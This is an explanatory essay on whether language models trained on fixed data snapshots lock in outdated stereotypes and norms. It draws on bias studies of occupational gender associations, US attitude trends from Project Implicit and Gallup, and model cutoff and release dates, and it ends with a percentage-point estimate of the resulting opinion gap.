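# Fixed training data and the persistence of stereotypes in AI models across time and cultures

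## Training snapshots and stereotypes in language models

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and by adding one word at a time it can write a story or answer a question. It learns these probabilities from the training snapshot, a very large, fixed body of text, mostly web pages, that the developer gathered up to some date. The cutoff date is the date after which, according to the developer, the snapshot contains no text.

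Text about people often reflects which groups do which work and what others think of them. A model's training data stays fixed after the cutoff date while societies keep changing. This is the basis for the claim that language models preserve associations about social groups that many readers have since given up, an effect that Emily Bender and co-authors named value-lock in 2021. A related complaint is that most of the text is in English, so models used around the world may reflect the stereotypes of one place.

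### How developers collect a snapshot

Most commercial developers disclose little about their training snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data in one sentence, as public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The data has a cutoff date of June 2026, and the company released the model on 1 September.

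The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes full details of how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 252.6 billion documents in 104 bulk copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short pages, pages full of repetition and everything that a language classifier did not label as English. This left about 38.8 billion documents, two thirds of which were exact copies of others. Removing those copies, and then all but the most recently crawled version of each set of near-copies, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut out repeated long passages, which left 9.7 billion.

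The developers then used software to sort the documents by topic and score them for quality. They repeated high-scoring text and dropped low-scoring text, which affects whose writing the model learns from. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. They also added other collections with different dates. The copy of Wikipedia, for example, dates from March 2023, almost two years before the cutoff for web pages.

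The word "snapshot" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a single moment, whereas the web archive behind such a collection has built up over many years. *CuraWeb* (2026), a similar collection, draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, 2013 to 2024, and reduces 184.9 billion raw documents to 39.1 billion in English. A model's knowledge of a given source may also end well before the stated cutoff, at what researchers call the effective cutoff. Developers partly acknowledge this. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide for customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January of that year.

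### Pretraining, fixed weights and post-training

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these weights. The training software feeds in a stretch of text from the snapshot, compares the model's probabilities with the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats these steps throughout pretraining. The larger version of Olmo 3 went through about 5.5 trillion tokens this way. Its pretraining, including two short stages on more selective text, took roughly 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors.

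After training, the developer freezes the weights, so conversations do not change them. A user can paste in this morning's news, and many products let a model search the web, but such text is only part of the input and has no effect on the next conversation. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an example from the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of conversations with Claude Opus 5. In them, Anthropic states that it suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls, and that "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

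Changing a model's weights takes more training, and a new model does not always have more recent training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer. Olmo 3 went through three rounds of post-training, which took about nine days in total: imitating example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and practising tasks whose results a program can check. Anthropic describes its own post-training as an effort to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written statement of values. Post-training also changes the model's weights, but it starts from the weights that pretraining produced.

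### One sentence about a nurse

If "she" follows phrases like "The nurse said that ..." more often than "he" does in the snapshot, the model learns to expect "she". During training, each "she" moves the weights slightly in one direction and each "he" moves them back. After enough text, the model gives "she" the higher probability because that improves its predictions. Millions of ordinary sentences in which a nurse happens to be a woman are enough to create this association, even if nobody writes that nursing is women's work. Because the model uses the same weights for every sentence, the association also affects sentences that never occurred in the snapshot.

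Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared gender bias in the pretraining data and output of OLMo 7B, an older model from the Allen Institute. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from the pretraining data and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations leaned female. They then had the base model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the ..." and counted again. As one might expect from a model trained to reproduce regularities in text, the output followed the data closely, but it also exaggerated the imbalance. Occupations were on average about 25 percentage points from an even split between men and women in the data, and about 35 points in the output. This is a correlation across occupations, and nobody retrained the model on altered text to see whether the output would change.

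Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, asked ten post-trained models to choose between "he", "she" and "they" in sentences about sixty occupations. Eight chose "she" for the nurse and eight chose "he" for the doctor. However, two small models chose "he" for every occupation and a third chose "she" for nearly all of them, so their choices for the nurse and doctor don't show a stereotype about those jobs in particular. The other seven all chose "she" for the nurse, while six of them chose "he" for the doctor and one chose "they".

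An association like this is only one influence on the output. If the text has already called a technician "they", the model should keep using "they", and it often does. Trinley and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to separate three influences: the pronoun already given for that person, the pronoun mentioned most recently, and the stereotype for the job. A mixture of the three accounted for at least 91% of the predictions in every model. When the text gives no pronoun, only the stereotype remains. Stereotypes also affect ordinary writing tasks. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) gave models longer passages that left a person's gender open. The models added "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors, and their additions never went against the stereotype.

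### Statistics, stereotypes, attitudes and norms

Most nurses in the United States are women. This is a statistic about a group, which can be checked with a labour survey. A stereotype is a belief or association that links a social group with a trait or role. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, trace the idea to Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) and describe stereotypes as mental shortcuts that are quick to use but sometimes unfair to individuals. We use the word here whether or not anyone endorses the association, so we don't need to decide whether models have beliefs. An attitude is a liking or disliking for a group. A norm is a community's shared expectation about what is acceptable to do or say, for instance that a letter to an unknown nurse should not open with "Dear Madam".

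People run these together constantly, and the mix-ups lead to bad inferences about models.

When a language model writes "she" for nurses, it is drawing on text, where women's share of an occupation can differ from their share in the workforce. In the data that Thaler and colleagues examined, women had a smaller share of most occupations than in US employment figures, and the base model's share was smaller still. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a comparable check on the base version of Olmo 3 and found the reverse. For nearly all of 84 occupations, it assumed a woman more often than the employment figures would suggest. The different methods may explain part of the gap between the two results, but employment figures would have been a poor guide to either model's behaviour. Most nurses are women, but a model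 that picks "she" every time treats all nurses as women.

A model can also stereotype a group without presenting it unfavourably. Gadhia and colleagues scored stories about workers for "regard", meaning how favourably the text presents the person. Stories about nurses scored well above stories about artists, and stories about mechanics scored well below. Where the prompt stated a gender, the base model presented women slightly more favourably than men, so a test for hostility towards women would have found none. Yet when the prompt left gender open, the odds that the worker was a woman were more than seven times as high for nurses as for artists, and the odds for carpenters were less than a hundredth of those for artists.

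A community's norms can condemn saying something that is statistically correct. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested this on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. GPT-4o typically answered 73% and Claude 67%. In another experiment, the models first worked through a similar puzzle about a pilot and a flight attendant. The models then rated a person who had been told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o typically gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Human participants in an earlier study gave 3 or 4.

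"Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word for this. In the hospital puzzle, both models estimated in almost every trial that no nurses perform surgery. If only doctors operate, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the person under judgment has made a mistake. That would justify a low mark for accuracy, but it does not explain why Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness every time. The models seem to have learned both a fact about who does which job and a rule about what one may say about it, and a researcher who measured only one would have missed the other.

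A language model can be out of date in more than one way, because employment, fiction and social norms can change separately. Women can enter a profession in large numbers while the characters in stories stay the same, and a remark can become unacceptable without any change in the employment figures. A model could be current in one of these areas and decades behind in another, so researchers who report a lag have to specify what is lagging.

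### The main kinds of test

Some tests examine how a model represents words rather than what it outputs. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can treat these numbers as a position in space and measure whether "nurse" lies closer to words like "she" and "woman" or to words like "he" and "man". The method also works on collections of old books, so it appeals to historians. However, Thaler and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that these distances may correlate only loosely with what a model does when given a task.

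Paired-sentence tests come a step closer to measuring a model's behaviour. They present two sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "It was his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and the same sentence about her husband, and record which one the model finds more probable. A model counts as biased if it rates the stereotypical version as more probable in more than half of the pairs. Two well-known collections are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared the gender items in both on a set of older models and found a rank correlation of only about 0.33 (a value of 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order), so a score from a single collection should be treated with some caution. StereoSet had relatively more items about personality traits, while CrowS-Pairs had more about behaviour. After the researchers cleaned up the sentences and balanced the types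 of stereotype, the correlation doubled to 0.67.

Researchers can test for stereotypes by having a model write open-ended stories. Gadhia and colleagues supplied an occupation and a level of education but no gender, and collected 9,600 short stories about fifteen kinds of worker. A second model then labelled each main character as male, female or neither. Writing a story is much closer to ordinary use than choosing between two sentences, but the results depend on the second model's labels, which were right about nine times in ten on stories where the researchers had specified the gender. Stories are an implicit test because researchers infer the association from choices the model makes while doing something else.

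Survey questions ask about a group explicitly. The researcher gives the model a question from an opinion poll, such as whether men make better political leaders than women, and compares its answers with those of human respondents. Post-training is most likely to produce acceptable answers when the questions are explicit, so a model that does well on a survey may still write a lopsided set of stories.

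Tests for bias also reflect the time and place in which they were made. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of these tests, reports that most exist only in English and that some take their occupations from US Department of Labor figures. A good score on one of them is weak evidence of how the same model performs in Hindi or Swahili. Opinion surveys have an advantage here because pollsters have asked the same questions in many countries over many years. Researchers can therefore check which country's and which year's respondents a model's answers most resemble. Country and year can be hard to separate, since an answer that was typical of one country twenty years ago may be typical of another now.

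## The argument that models lock in older norms

The best-known argument that language models lock in older norms takes up four paragraphs of a fourteen-page paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, set out the costs and risks of building ever larger language models, and in one short section they considered what happens when the training data stands still while social views change. (Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as Shmargaret Shmitchell.) The argument runs roughly like this:

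1. Social movements create new norms and new language, partly in order to challenge the accepted account of events.
2. A fixed snapshot either predates the new language or contains so much other text that the model learns it incompletely.
3. Training a large model again from scratch costs so much that even large companies probably cannot do it often enough to keep up.
4. Systems built on the model therefore risk reinforcing "older, less-inclusive understandings".

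The original verb in the last step is "reifies", which here means to treat a passing view as a fixed fact. Bender and colleagues call this value-lock. They present it as a risk and report no measurement of it.

Their example is Black Lives Matter, the US movement against racism and police violence that took shape after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. It comes from *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (Twyman, Keegan and Shaw, 2016), a study of the editing history of 42 Wikipedia articles, 37 of them about the deaths of African Americans. By April 2016, editors had made 86,940 revisions to these articles and their discussion pages and redirects. As the movement grew, editors covered new events faster and more fully, and they revised articles about earlier deaths in light of the new ones.

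This is good evidence that a movement can quickly change what people write, but it involves no language model, and it also complicates the argument. When Wikipedia's editors revise an article, the new version replaces the old one, so a copy made in 2016 contains the later account of a shooting in 2009. A fresh snapshot of such a source therefore includes the new framing even for old events. Most of the web isn't revised this way, and a newspaper report from 2009 usually stays as its author left it.

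Bender and colleagues caution that some movements leave little text behind. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest and focus on dramatic or violent scenes, so their coverage is nearly always critical. Training models more often cannot fix this, because nobody wrote the missing text. A model trained on the latest news could still misrepresent what the people in a movement think.

They also doubt that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, selected set of texts, would solve the problem by itself. Somebody would have to find texts that capture the new framing and a way to test whether the model had learned how that framing challenges the old one. Three months later, OpenAI published *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), which uses this kind of fine-tuning to adjust a pretrained model to "predefined norms". The method was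 cheaper than full retraining, but people still had to choose the norms and prepare the examples.

### Slow retraining and old text

The claim about retraining costs has held up least well. Pretraining can now be done in weeks, and some models are released a few months after their cutoff dates. New models are not always trained on newer text, but large companies can afford to train more often than Bender and colleagues expected.

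Frequent retraining would be a serious problem for the argument if value-lock depended on slow retraining. However, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also suggests that new framings may get "lost in the big-ness of data", which could happen even in a snapshot collected yesterday. Suppose every writer replaces an old term for a group with a new one on the same day. The snapshot already holds twelve years of earlier text, and each year contributes the same amount. After one year, the new term accounts for one thirteenth of the uses, or about 8%. It takes twelve years to reach half, even if a developer trains a new model every month.

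The way a model produces text can make this worse. Laura Weidinger and co-authors at DeepMind note in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that software often picks the most probable next word. In the example above, such software would write the old term every time for twelve years, even when almost half of the text used the new one.

The example is crude because the amount of text on the web changes from year to year, and developers repeat some documents and drop others. More importantly, a model can learn that the new term goes with recent text and the old one with older text, and use whichever suits the passage. The important case is then a prompt that doesn't indicate a date, and arithmetic alone cannot predict which term the model will use there.

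*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) tested language models on text written after their training data ended. The models' predictions got worse the later the text was written, and making the models larger did not solve the problem. The researchers then kept updating a model's weights as news articles arrived. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 1.25% overall but by almost 40% for newly emerging words. The updated model also got worse at predicting older text.

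So a fixed snapshot does make a model worse at predicting newer text, and much of the problem seems to be with new vocabulary, which movements produce. But predicting words is different from stereotyping people. A model may fail to predict a new politician's name even if its associations about nurses are no more dated than people's. Lazaridou and co-authors do suggest, also using Black Lives Matter as their example, that models trained before 2020 might produce outdated and biased language about such movements, but they did not test this.

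In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) objected that none of the dangers described in the original paper has anything to do with a model's size. He is mostly right about value-lock, since a small model trained on the same old text would be just as dated. Size matters to the argument only because larger models cost more to retrain.

### Whether newer norms have to be better

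Goldberg's other objection was political. He argued that Bender and colleagues want models to reflect the world as they think it should be, and that their view of how it should be is "very much north-american and left-leaning". He considered a model that reflects its training text as it stands at least as legitimate. He was criticizing a later part of the paper, on harms, and he recommended the part that contains the value-lock argument as important reading. But his objection also applies to value-lock, because the phrase "older, less-inclusive" assumes that the older norm is worse.

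The claim that models lag behind changing norms does not require the assumption that society has made moral progress. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) gives the example of a chatbot that advises someone to go out and meet friends, which is normally sensible but was illegal in most countries for a time under Covid-19 restrictions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) uses remote work, which many employers once considered unprofessional and now accept. If a country became less tolerant, a model trained on older data would preserve the more inclusive norm, and some people who worry about value-lock would presumably welcome that.

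Whether a lag does harm therefore depends on the norm, and people disagree about norms. Bender and colleagues accept this when they discuss #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment. They write that any algorithmic definition of inappropriate sexual language will agree with some people's views and conflict with others', and that keeping the old definition is a political choice too. This seems to me the best answer to Goldberg about products, because a chatbot that writes a letter has to choose an opening, and no opening is neutral.

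Curation also has risks. Roman Werpachowski, replying under Goldberg's post, pointed out that selecting texts by hand can replace the accidental bias of the web with the bias of whoever selects them, as has often happened in social science. Small collections can also miss small groups. One dataset that researchers often use to study fairness in lending has only 1,000 entries, too few to describe the problems of a minority like Germany's 60,000 Sorbs.

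### Describing a norm and reinforcing it

A model that contains an old norm may be useful. Goldberg mentions historians and sociologists who would like to train a model on a body of text and keep all its biases, because they want to study them. A filter for abusive messages also needs training text that includes slurs so that it can recognise them. Goldberg would rather deal with unwanted output in the application than in the language model. Weidinger and co-authors (2021) make a similar exception for models meant to represent a particular community and time.

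A commenter on Goldberg's post, who signed as MadamePratolungo, replied that text collected from the web is not the same as the world. The commenter argued that a model of Reddit suits an anthropologist of Reddit but is a poor source of reliable information about Muslims, whom GPT-3 associated with violence and terrorism. Goldberg answered that he had meant only that the text of Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit. He conceded that current models probably do not reflect even that accurately, because they exaggerate what is common and neglect what is rare. Thaler and colleagues studied a model that exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data, which is consistent with Goldberg's point.

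This leaves a gap in the last step of the argument. A model may be able to explain that business letters once opened with "Dear Sir", it may open a letter that way today when the user has said nothing about the recipient, and a person who reads many such letters may keep using the phrase longer. Only the first is harmless knowledge of the past. Value-lock requires at least the second, and the word "reifies" suggests an effect on readers as well. Bender and colleagues describe how this effect could arise, through people who circulate the output and later models that learn from it, but a dated letter is not by itself evidence that anyone's views have changed.

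Much of the later criticism of the paper has focused on a separate claim, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that puts words together without reference to meaning. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, rejects that description entirely but grants that the paper raises many valid ethical concerns. The value-lock argument would still hold if Gyges were right, since a system that understood its training text could still fall back on the norms most common in it.

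### How later work used the claim

In December 2021, Weidinger and co-authors included the idea in a long survey of risks, calling it "value lock-in". They wrote that a model which fixes the norms of one moment might make it harder for people to change those norms, for instance by reclaiming a slur such as "queer". They placed the topic under "exclusionary norms", which they classed as an observed risk, but their only evidence about time was work by Lazaridou and co-authors on predicting text written after a model's training data.

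The shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), does not fill the gap. It keeps the warning about norms getting "locked in" and the label "observed". Its "Evidence" section cites a finding that GPT-3 tends to give a common answer such as "America" when the right one is a rarer place, such as a town in Namibia. That finding shows a bias towards frequent words, which may well contribute to value-lock, but it has nothing to do with dates.

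Later catalogues of AI risks repeated the label. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large catalogue of published AI risks, started from this taxonomy, including its entry for exclusionary norms as an observed risk. An entry in PromptRiskDB, another catalogue, repeats the phrase about older, less inclusive understandings and adds that many products built on one model could share its biases. These mentions mostly add citations rather than new evidence, so counting them would overstate the support for the claim.

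*Hatevolution* (2025) presents evidence that fixed tests for hate speech become unreliable as the language of hate changes, which supports the demand by Bender and colleagues for better ways to evaluate new framings. However, this evidence concerns the tests rather than the models, and a model could pass or fail an outdated test for many reasons.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled a related worry mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of that person's values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, while the assistant's influence moves the person a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate. Social conditions also pull the person towards whatever values suit the present. If conditions drift steadily and there are no random changes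 or influence from neighbours, the equations imply that people's values lag 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would without an assistant. The lag doubles when α and λ are equal, and keeps growing if the assistant never updates its estimate.

The model shows that the strength of the influence matters as much as the speed of updating. But Tomašev and colleagues assumed that influence when they built the model, and in it an estimate of people's own past values holds them back. An old collection of web pages might have a weaker effect, or none.

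### The philosophers' "value lock-in"

Weidinger and co-authors chose an unfortunate name, because philosophers use "value lock-in" for something much larger. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which no one can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that gives a very capable AI system a constitution to enforce and stores copies of the system's weights in several places. The government could then reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted.

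Value-lock and MacAskill's value lock-in both involve fixed weights, but in MacAskill's scenario powerful people preserve the old model on purpose. Value-lock can happen without anyone intending it, and it may end when the developer trains a better model. The economist Robin Hanson, in a review called *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that lasting a long time does not give an entity stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change what they value. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that values could be locked in forever, but it hardly affects a claim about a lag of ten or twenty years. Some researchers now use "value lock-in" for both ideas. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tests for whether AI systems can follow moral change, applies the term to biased beliefs that present-day systems might entrench across a society.

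### What would have to be true

For value-lock to occur in the full sense that Bender and colleagues describe, the following would have to hold:

1. Norms about social groups change noticeably between one training snapshot and the next, or older wording still outweighs newer wording in a fresh snapshot.
2. Models that learn from the text of different periods acquire different stereotypes, in line with what people wrote at the time.
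3. When a prompt gives no date, a model's answers resemble the norms of an earlier period more than those of the present.
4. Post-training leaves these older defaults in place, or replaces them with norms that go out of date in turn.
5. Where the model's norm differs from the current one, the model's is usually the less inclusive.
6. People who read or use the output keep the older norm for longer than they otherwise would.

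## How fast attitudes change and how often models are replaced

Value-lock can occur only if views about social groups change noticeably while a model and its training data stay the same. For decades, pollsters and psychologists have tracked how fast these views change, and developers publish enough dates to estimate how often models and their training data are replaced. For views that change gradually, the gap between current views and those in the training data is only a few percentage points.

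### Falling bias from 2007 to 2020

One of the largest records of American attitudes comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their feelings about social groups. They rate their explicit preference between two groups on a scale from −3 to +3. Zero means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for the culturally dominant group, such as for straight people over gay people.

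They also take an Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. In the body-weight version, they sort pictures and words. Some rounds pair thin people with good words and fat people with bad words, and other rounds swap the pairs. The score is the difference in average response time between the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of the response times. Someone equally fast in both arrangements scores zero. These tests measure liking and disliking, so they do not show whether people still picture a nurse as a woman.

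Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes: IV*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests that people in the United States took between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, by between 22% (age) and 98% (race). Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. A model that exactly reproduced the implicit attitudes of 2007 would therefore have been much more biased about sexuality than test-takers were in 2020, but about equally biased about age.

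Psychologists dispute what the implicit scores mean. *New study challenges the core assumption ...* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of about 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, which suggests that the scores depend more on people's deliberate efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. A steady trend in the scores could still reflect social change, but the explicit answers and ordinary polls are easier to interpret.

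### The reversal after 2020

The decline then stopped. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper by Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), added 2.5 million US respondents from 2021 to 2024 and a new topic, transgender people. It reports that both explicit and implicit bias rose on every topic. For sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, explicit bias rose by 10% to 108% and implicit bias by 6% to 13%.

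The table gives their trend values at the start of 2007, the start of 2021 and the end of 2024.

| Topic | Implicit 2007 | Implicit 2021 | Implicit 2024 | Explicit 2007 | Explicit 2021 | Explicit 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
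| Disability | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Body weight | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Transgender | – | 0.12 | 0.13 | – | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The largest percentage changes come from tiny starting values. The 108% rise for skin tone was from 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from −3 to +3, and a change to the skin-tone test in 2023 makes that figure less certain. The 79% rise for race was from −0.04 to −0.01. The average respondent very slightly preferred Black people in 2021 and had almost no preference by the end of 2024, so this rise brought the average closer to neutral. In raw points, the largest changes in explicit attitudes were for body weight and transgender people, at 0.07 each, but these were changes of only 11% and 16%.

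Much of this is better described as a stall than a reversal. Implicit bias about sexuality had fallen by 0.20 since 2007, and it regained about 0.01 in four years. Forecasts based on Charlesworth and Banaji's earlier data had predicted that it would fall by another 44% between 2021 and 2024, but it rose by 9%. The forecasts had wide margins, however, and on every topic that had one, at least 90% of the monthly averages stayed within its 95% range.

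The averages also hide some large differences between groups. On the explicit question about sexuality, conservatives rose from 0.82 to 1.11 in four years, while liberals moved further towards preferring gay people. On race, the two groups moved in parallel. Younger respondents had led the decline in bias before 2020, but afterwards they generally moved towards bias faster than older ones. Younger respondents' average on the implicit sexuality test rose from 0.02 to 0.07, still far below the older respondents' 0.27.

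### A check against national polls

Project Implicit's visitors choose to take part, and they differ from the US population as a whole. About two thirds are women, 81% are college-educated and the average age is 30. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that the mix of gender, race, education, age and politics stayed the same throughout. This makes 2024 comparable with 2007, but the mix reflects the website's visitors over those 18 years, not the US population. The trends also held among people taking a test for the first time, which makes practice an unlikely explanation.

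Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports national poll results that moved in the same direction for sexuality and gender. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% of US adults in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 65% by May 2026. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62%. The share who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38%. These results are closer to a measure of norms than the Project Implicit scores are, because the questions are about what is acceptable and what the law should allow. The questions do not cover race, age or weight, so they cannot confirm the small increases there.

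Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support stayed at 87%.

There is less evidence from other countries. Charlesworth and colleagues cite international data from before 2020 in which bias also declined, often fastest among younger people. Their new analysis excludes people outside the United States, so it cannot show whether the reversal also happened elsewhere. This matters because companies usually sell the same model in many countries. If attitudes soften in one country and harden in another, the attitudes in the same training text can be less accepting than those in the first country and more accepting than those in the second.

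### When the older view is the more accepting one

Bender and colleagues warned about "older, less-inclusive" understandings. When they wrote, Americans' answers to Gallup's questions about gay people had been growing more inclusive for about two decades, so older views were also less inclusive. That is no longer always true. A model that answered exactly as Americans did in 2022 would be out of date but more inclusive than the public, supporting same-sex marriage six percentage points more often than Americans did in May 2026.

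When attitudes return to earlier levels, it is harder to say which data is out of date. According to Gallup, Republicans' views on the morality of gay relations now resemble those they held between 2005 and 2014. Republicans' opinions from 2010 may therefore be a better guide to their current views on this issue than their opinions from 2022.

Retraining on newer text is the obvious remedy for value-lock, but it could make a model less accepting if public attitudes have become less accepting. That would depend on what people wrote as well as what they told pollsters, and the two can differ. The attitudes of people who write a lot online may have shifted further than the average adult's, or in the opposite direction.

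### Release dates and stated cutoffs

Developers now replace their models within months, as the next table shows. Anthropic listed the cutoffs of its older models on a help page in May 2026, and its other cutoffs come from the August and October 2026 versions of its *Claude Fable 5* and from its *Models overview*. The company's Transparency Hub (2026) gives release months for the 5.5 models, and *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the blog Headless Mode, gives dates for the two oldest. For OpenAI's model, the cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the release date is when it launched on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column counts from the end of the cutoff month.

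| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Months between (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | August 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 (EU) | May 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 September 2026 (AWS) | 30 April 2026 | 4 |
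| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2–3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |

Opus 5.5 came out about ten months after Opus 4.5, and its training cutoff is ten months later. In that line of models, at least, the gap between training cutoff and release is not growing.

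The training cutoff advances in jumps. Opus 4.6 came out more than two months after Opus 4.5 with the same cutoff, and Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1. This can happen when a developer redoes only the post-training and releases the result under a new number, or when it pretrains several models of different sizes on the same text. The stated dates do not show which happened, but in both cases customers get a new model without newer text.

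A single cutoff date is also a simplification. Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model for the EU market, describes many datasets with different cutoff dates and some data from as late as July 2026, the month of release. Anthropic's web crawler had collected pages since March 2024, and the training data also included material from Common Crawl and printed texts.

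The date can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data through July 2025, but its August 2026 comparison of models lists the model's knowledge cutoff as February 2025. Haiku 4.5 was still Anthropic's current small model that August. When Haiku 5.5 came out in October, the older model's data was 14 months old by the July date and 19 months old by the February date.

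### Old models that stay in use

A newer model does not help people whose software still runs on the old one. A business that builds a product on a language model tests its instructions against one version, and a replacement may respond differently to them. OpenAI therefore lets customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. People using the product may not know which version it runs on.

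Cloud companies promise to keep models available for long periods for the same reason. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* commits Amazon to keeping a model on its Bedrock service for at least twelve months after launch. GPT-6 Astra will stay there until at least September 2027, when its training data will be more than 16 months old. Anthropic had moved Fable 5 to "legacy" status by October 2026, four months after its release, but will not retire it before June 2027.

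Some models last much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023. Users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it after some paying customers complained, and then announced in *Retiring GPT-4o ...* (2026) that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, though developers could still build on it.

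Claude Opus 3 is an extreme case. Anthropic trained it on data through August 2023 and formally retired it, but kept it available to paying subscribers because people valued its character. In June 2026 it was still on the company's list of models, and its newest training data was almost three years old.

### The gap in percentage points

To combine the two rates, suppose that support for a position changes by 1.5 percentage points a year, that a model's training data ends nine months before release, and that the model stays in service for twelve months. The rate of 1.5 points is close to that for same-sex marriage, where support rose 44 points in the 26 years to 2022, or about 1.7 a year, and then fell 6 points in four years, or 1.5 a year. The nine-month gap is longer than any in the table, to allow for a model whose reliable knowledge ends several months before its stated cutoff.

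If the model reproduces public opinion exactly as it stood when the data ended, then:

- at release, the data is 0.75 years old and the gap is 1.5 × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 points;
- at the end of service, the data is 1.75 years old and the gap is 1.5 × 1.75 ≈ 2.6 points.

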